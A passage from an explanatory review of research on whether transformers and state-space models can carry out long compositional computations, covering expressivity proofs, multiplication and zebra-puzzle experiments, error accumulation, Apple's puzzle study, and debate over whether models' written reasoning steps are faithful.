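This is consistent with the result that L steps are enough however large the tables are, because the earlier theorem makes the chain of lookups longer as the table grows. Its proof uses about √(n/(Hdp))/100 lookups and shows that the transformer needs roughly one step for each. Kozachinskiy and colleagues also read the theorem as requiring a number of steps proportional to the number of functions. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2025), in *Ehrenfeucht-Haussler Rank and Chain of Thought*, proved that a one-layer transformer with hard attention needs exactly one step per function.

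A thousand lookups therefore take only about a thousand steps. The theorem is also far from applying at practical sizes. With the constant in the proof, a GPT-3-sized layer would need a table of about two billion entries for the chain to be even one lookup long.

Other outlets repeated the claim with fewer qualifications. In February 2025, Mind Matters' *Programmers admit fundamental limits to chatbot thinking* quoted the end of Ananthaswamy's article and told readers they could believe "either the hands-on programmers or the celebs", meaning technology executives and other prominent optimists. But the researchers quoted in Quanta Magazine worked at universities and the Allen Institute. The Mind Matters piece also presented the proofs as an admission about thinking, although they concern what a network can compute in a fixed number of layers.

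### State-space models

Ananthaswamy also wrote that some state-space models, a newer alternative to transformers, "show similar limitations". Like the recurrent layers of Olmo Hybrid, these models have a fixed-size memory called the state. For each token, the model multiplies the state by a matrix and adds a vector.

Zubić, Soldá and colleagues (2024), in *Limits of Deep Learning*, adapted the argument about Faye, Grace and Xavier to these models. However long Faye's table is, its effect on a state of d numbers can be described by one matrix and one vector, which together contain d² + d numbers. A single layer must therefore fail on some prompts when (d² + d)p is less than n log n. They also proved that the number of written steps must grow with the table, and conjectured that no constant number of layers is enough for long chains.

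*On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (Zubić, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the limit to several layers. When the prompt gives a starting value and then K tables in order, K + 1 layers can follow the chain, each with a state of just one number. With only L layers and L + 3 tables of n entries each, d²p must be at least proportional to n/L³.

Writing steps after reading the prompt removes this limit for transformers but not for state-space models, because a transformer can look back at the tables at every step, while a state-space model has only what its state has kept. However, a single layer is enough if a state-space model can write a token after each token it reads, because it can then keep track of its place in the chain as it reads the tables. Zubić and colleagues prove this for an idealized model, and their construction may not work in a practical design.

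State-space models also have trouble looking up a single bit in a list when its position is given after the list. Kozachinskiy and colleagues proved that no fixed number of small state-space layers can do this, even with infinitely precise numbers. One small transformer layer can. In their experiments with lists of 64 bits, networks with up to four layers of Mamba, a well-known state-space model, consistently failed to learn the task.

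## January 2025 to July 2026: failed multiplications and the dispute over reasoning

Ananthaswamy's article in Quanta Magazine relies on experiments as well as proofs. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested language models, mainly GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4, between January and May 2023. Companies weren't yet selling reasoning models then, and the results were more than a year and a half old when the article appeared.

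### Three tasks for GPT-4

The team chose three compositional tasks. The first was multiplying numbers of up to five digits. The second was solving the zebra puzzle, in which the solver uses clues such as "The Englishman lives in the red house" to work out who lives in each house in a row, what pet they keep, what they drink and so on. The third was picking numbers from a list to get the largest possible sum without picking two neighbors. From 3, 2, 1, 5, 2, for example, the best choice is 3 and 5.

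For each problem, the team drew a computation graph, a diagram of the steps in one algorithm. Each node is a value, and arrows lead to it from the values it depends on. To multiply 49 by 7, the algorithm computes 7 × 9 = 63, writes 3 and carries 6, then computes 7 × 4 + 6 = 34 and writes 34 in front of the 3 to get 343. The length of the longest path through the graph is the number of steps that have to happen in sequence. The team also used the graph to check each written step of a model's solution separately.

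According to Quanta Magazine, GPT-4 correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 59% of the time, but two four-digit numbers only 4% of the time. GPT-4 solved every logic puzzle with two houses and two attributes per house, 10% of those with four houses and four attributes, and none with five of each.

To test whether the models had seen too few examples, the team trained GPT-3 further on 1.8 million multiplications with their answers, in sizes up to three digits by three and four digits by two. GPT-3 became almost perfect at new problems of these sizes, but got only 2% right when multiplying four-digit numbers by three-digit numbers.

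Dziri and colleagues then trained GPT-3 on scratchpads that show the method step by step. The scratchpad for 35 × 90 lists every one-digit product, every carry, the partial products and the final sum. After training on problems of up to three digits by two, GPT-3 was again almost perfect at the sizes it had seen but failed at larger ones, which only need more steps of the same kind. Training for much longer, at a cost of $90,000, didn't help.

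### Right answers from wrong steps

Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models matched pieces of computations from their training data instead of applying a general procedure. Some digits of a product are easy to get this way. The last digit depends only on the last digits of the two factors, and the factors' first digits together supply about 79% of the information about the product's first digit. For the next-to-last digit, no pair of input digits supplies more than 11%. The models learned such shortcuts and often got the easy digits right in answers that were otherwise wrong.

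The team also found that when a model answered correctly, the partial computations it needed had appeared more often in the training data. This is only a correlation. Steps that involve zeros, for instance, might be both more common and easier.

The scratchpads provide more direct evidence. GPT-3 correctly multiplied some four-digit numbers by two-digit numbers, a size missing from its scratchpad training. But 82.3% of these correct answers came after at least one mistake in the written steps, so those steps did not validly derive the answer. The team suggests that GPT-3 may have seen many of the products, without the steps, in its original training data.

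### How errors accumulate

Dziri and colleagues also gave a mathematical reason to expect failure on long problems. If a model gets each step wrong with probability ε, independently of the other steps, and a single mistake makes the answer wrong, its chance of getting all n steps right is (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, the model has about a 37% chance of getting a hundred steps right and about a 0.004% chance of getting a thousand right.

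When each step uses the result of the one before, a model might also recover from a mistake. Let sₙ be the chance that the result is right after n steps, and let c be the highest chance that a step leads from a wrong result back to a right one. Then

sₙ ≤ (1 − ε)sₙ₋₁ + c(1 − sₙ₋₁)

and as n grows, this upper limit approaches c/(c + ε). The team assumes that c is much smaller than ε, because a model that continues from a wrong number will rarely arrive at the right one by luck. If ε is 1% and c is 0.01%, the limit is about 1%. But if a model rereads its work and has a 50% chance of repairing a mistake at each step, the limit is 0.5/0.51, or about 98%, however long the problem is. The argument therefore says little about models that often notice their own mistakes. Nor is it specific to transformers, since it applies to any method that sometimes errs, including a person with a pencil.

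Without recovery, real models can behave much as the first formula predicts. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, except in a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. Many mistakes occurred at "close carries", where the digits in a column add up to 9 or 10 and the model wrongly carries or fails to carry. In problems with 15 such columns, the first mistake came roughly where it would if errors were independent, though several models did better than predicted on the last of these columns.

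### What the article left out

Ananthaswamy reported the test scores and the failure on larger multiplications but left out the scratchpad training, which makes the evidence in Quanta Magazine look weaker than it was. A reader who knows only about the training on questions and answers can object that nobody showed GPT-3 how to multiply, but the researchers had.

The article also names OpenAI's o1 among the largest language models but doesn't report its performance, although a result was available. In AIhub's *Why ChatGPT struggles with math* (November 2024), Yuntian Deng of the University of Waterloo explained that o1 struggled with numbers of more than nine digits, while GPT-4o already struggled with four-digit numbers. Before the article appeared, then, a reasoning model could handle numbers well beyond the sizes in Dziri's tests.

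A bigger problem is that the article presents the failures and Peng's proofs as if both showed the same limit. The experiments are better evidence about what transformers learn in training than about what they can compute. Dziri and colleagues write that all their tasks belong to a class that transformers can express. This is right for multiplication, which is in TC0, but it needs qualifying for zebra puzzles. *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) points out that puzzles of arbitrary size are NP-complete, so unless P equals NP, no transformer can solve all of them, even with polynomially many written steps. But that result is about puzzles that grow without limit, so it can't explain why GPT-4 failed with four houses.

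An addition experiment in the same Quanta Magazine article supports the same conclusion. Tom Goldstein, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, and colleagues added information about position to each digit's embedding, the vector that represents it, without adding any written steps. After training on 20-digit numbers, the model added 100-digit numbers with 98% accuracy, compared with about 3% for a model without the extra information. Ananthaswamy writes that such successes increasingly look like short-term fixes, but if the trouble lies in learning, a change that helps a network learn addresses the cause.

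### Why training misses multiplication

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025), the study behind the University of Chicago article on multiplication, shows in detail how training can go wrong. The researchers trained small transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers and write the lowest digit first. Let the digits of the factors be a₀, a₁, … and b₀, b₁, …, starting from the lowest. Digit k of the product is the last digit of a total, which is the sum of all the products aᵢbⱼ for which i + j = k, plus the carry from the digit before. The rest of the total is the next carry.

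The middle digits need the most products and a carry that depends on everything before it. Under standard training, a two-layer network soon learned the lowest two digits and the highest one, and later the third-lowest, but never the four in between. It got about 81% of digits right but only about 1% of whole answers, and a 12-layer network did no better.

Accuracy rose to 99% when training also required the two-layer network to predict the running total for each digit. Another method, implicit chain of thought, reached 100%. It starts training with worked solutions and removes eight of their tokens in each round, until the network has to answer without writing any steps. In the resulting network, the first layer computes products of digit pairs and stores them at earlier tokens, and the second layer collects the ones it needs.

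These networks therefore multiply in a single pass, but they were tested only on numbers of the same length as in training, so the results don't show whether they can handle larger problems, which was Dziri's question. The remedy also requires someone to know in advance which intermediate value the network should learn. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty to writing numbers in a single line. If the one-digit products are laid out in a grid, each step needs only nearby values, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. This shows how simple the task can be, but it doesn't make a language model that reads ordinary text better at multiplication.

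In *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) proved that standard training can teach a one-layer transformer to follow a sequence of changes step by step, as in the shell game with five cups. For rearrangements like those of the cups, the trained network only handles problems up to a constant factor longer than its examples. But if it then trains on its own solutions, it can double the length it handles in each round, up to the maximum length in the model. The theorem covers a simplified network on an artificial task, but it shows that failure on longer problems can depend on the training method.

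### Newer models

In *LLM Mental Math*, the GitHub user sanand0 (2025) gave dozens of models seven multiplications, five times each. In May 2025 OpenAI's reasoning models solved all but the largest problem, nine digits by nine. In June 2026 GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all 35 answers right. The test is informal. The improvement on the largest problem is also uncertain, because the 2025 version compared answers with a rounded product and may have marked correct ones as wrong. But three-digit and four-digit multiplication, which GPT-4 failed at in 2023, is no longer difficult for the best models.

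Multiplication remains difficult for small models that have to answer immediately. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) found that Qwen3.5-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, got 26.5% of three-digit products right. Its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. When the tens digit was wrong, it still had the right parity (odd or even) 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% for random guesses. The model apparently tracks a number's rough size and parity better than its exact digits. Similar models from Google and Meta did not show this bias toward the right parity.

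Models have made similar progress on zebra puzzles. Lin and colleagues, including Ashish Sabharwal and three of Dziri's coauthors, tested models on 1,000 puzzles with two to six houses and two to six attributes. OpenAI's o1 solved 81.0% and DeepSeek-R1 78.7%, while the best model without reasoning training, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 36.2%. Accuracy still dropped as the puzzles grew. A puzzle with four houses and four attributes has about 330,000 possible arrangements, and one with five of each has about 25 billion.

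*From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (2026) reports that a version of OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest score on the official leaderboard in June 2026, at 91.7%. That version is dated 31 January 2025, the day Ananthaswamy's article appeared. The clues differ from those in Dziri's puzzles, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the failures of 2023 clearly didn't mark a fixed limit for language models.

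### Whether the written steps are reasoning

In a July 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine, Pavlus asks whether the steps that newer models write explain their success. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, told Pavlus that writing the steps improves results, but that the text isn't necessarily faithful to what happens inside the model. She added that much of the text isn't even useful, since one can take it out.

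Researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, found that 30% to 60% of the reasoning steps had "minimal causal impact" on the answers to benchmark math questions. Subbarao Kambhampati's lab at Arizona State University replaced correct steps with wrong or irrelevant ones, and performance on a formal reasoning task didn't get worse. William Merrill told Pavlus that nothing guarantees a chain of thought is meaningful.

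Kambhampati's working hypothesis is that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", something between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On this view, the tokens work like mumbling to jog one's memory. They make the model more likely to produce suitable text from what it absorbed in training, regardless of what the tokens mean. This could also explain why models have improved most in mathematics and programming, where automatic checks provide a clear training signal.

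The hypothesis fits the experiments with irrelevant steps, but it can't fully explain every task. If a problem needs more sequential steps than a single pass allows, some tokens have to carry intermediate results, possibly in a form that people can't read, and meaningless dots can't carry them. A model that succeeds despite irrelevant steps probably does the necessary work within its layers or while writing the answer. The hypothesis is also hard to test as it stands, because it doesn't specify how far a new problem can differ from the training data before retrieval should fail.

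### Apple's puzzles

Kambhampati thought a study by Apple had found the point where models can no longer follow the steps they learned in training. The study, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), tested reasoning models such as o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four kinds of puzzles in increasing sizes. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

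On easy puzzles, models without reasoning training did as well as or better than the reasoning models. On medium puzzles the reasoning models did better, and beyond a certain size both kinds scored zero. Near that size the reasoning models also began to write fewer tokens, although they were well below their token limit. Giving them the algorithm for solving the puzzle didn't help.

Accumulated errors may partly explain the sharp drop in accuracy. A tower of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. A model that makes 99.9% of moves correctly and never recovers from a mistake would solve about 88% of puzzles with 7 disks, 36% with 10 and less than 2% with 12. Accumulated errors don't explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder.

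*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects that Apple's study confuses a long solution with a difficult one. The Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks takes 32,767 moves, so a budget of 64,000 tokens allows fewer than two per move. In a preliminary test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and other models instead wrote a program that prints the solution, with very high accuracy and in under 5,000 tokens. This shows that they could state the method, but the program is a standard textbook example, and writing it doesn't show that they could carry out the method themselves. Tal Linzen of New York University and Google, whose lab found results similar to Apple's, told Quanta Magazine that an AI system should apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not one calls this reasoning.

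Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI called the Apple results "wrong" and attributed them to a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete. He said models from GPT-5.5 onward don't have this problem. Pavlus's essay reports no new test on Apple's puzzles, and Apple didn't make its researchers available. GPT-5.5's perfect score in sanand0's multiplication test is consistent with Bubeck's reply, but that test requires far fewer steps than solving a tall Tower of Hanoi.

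### New proofs

In May 2026 a reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open math problem. When Pavlus asked whether the model had used outside tools such as a proof checker, Bubeck replied that the chain of thought was public and that the model reasons as a human would. But as Pavlus points out in Quanta Magazine, OpenAI had released a summary that two experts rewrote with the help of another model, so outsiders can't use it to test whether the original chain of thought was faithful or necessary.

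A larger result followed the essay in November 2026. Understanding AI (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and had found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

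No finished solution to either problem existed for the models to retrieve. If "approximate retrieval" includes assembling new proofs like these from familiar pieces, the term covers much of what mathematicians do, and how it differs from reasoning needs to be defined more precisely. The Riemann proof also shows that accumulated errors don't prevent AI from contributing to very long arguments. With a proof checker, a model can find a wrong step and try again, which raises c, the chance of recovery in Dziri's formula.

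For the same reason, a correct proof shows little about how often the model's unaided steps are right. It also can't show whether the text the model wrote while working matched the computation inside the network. To learn that, researchers would have to change or remove parts of the text and see whether the answer changes, or examine the network directly, as Bai and colleagues did for multiplication.
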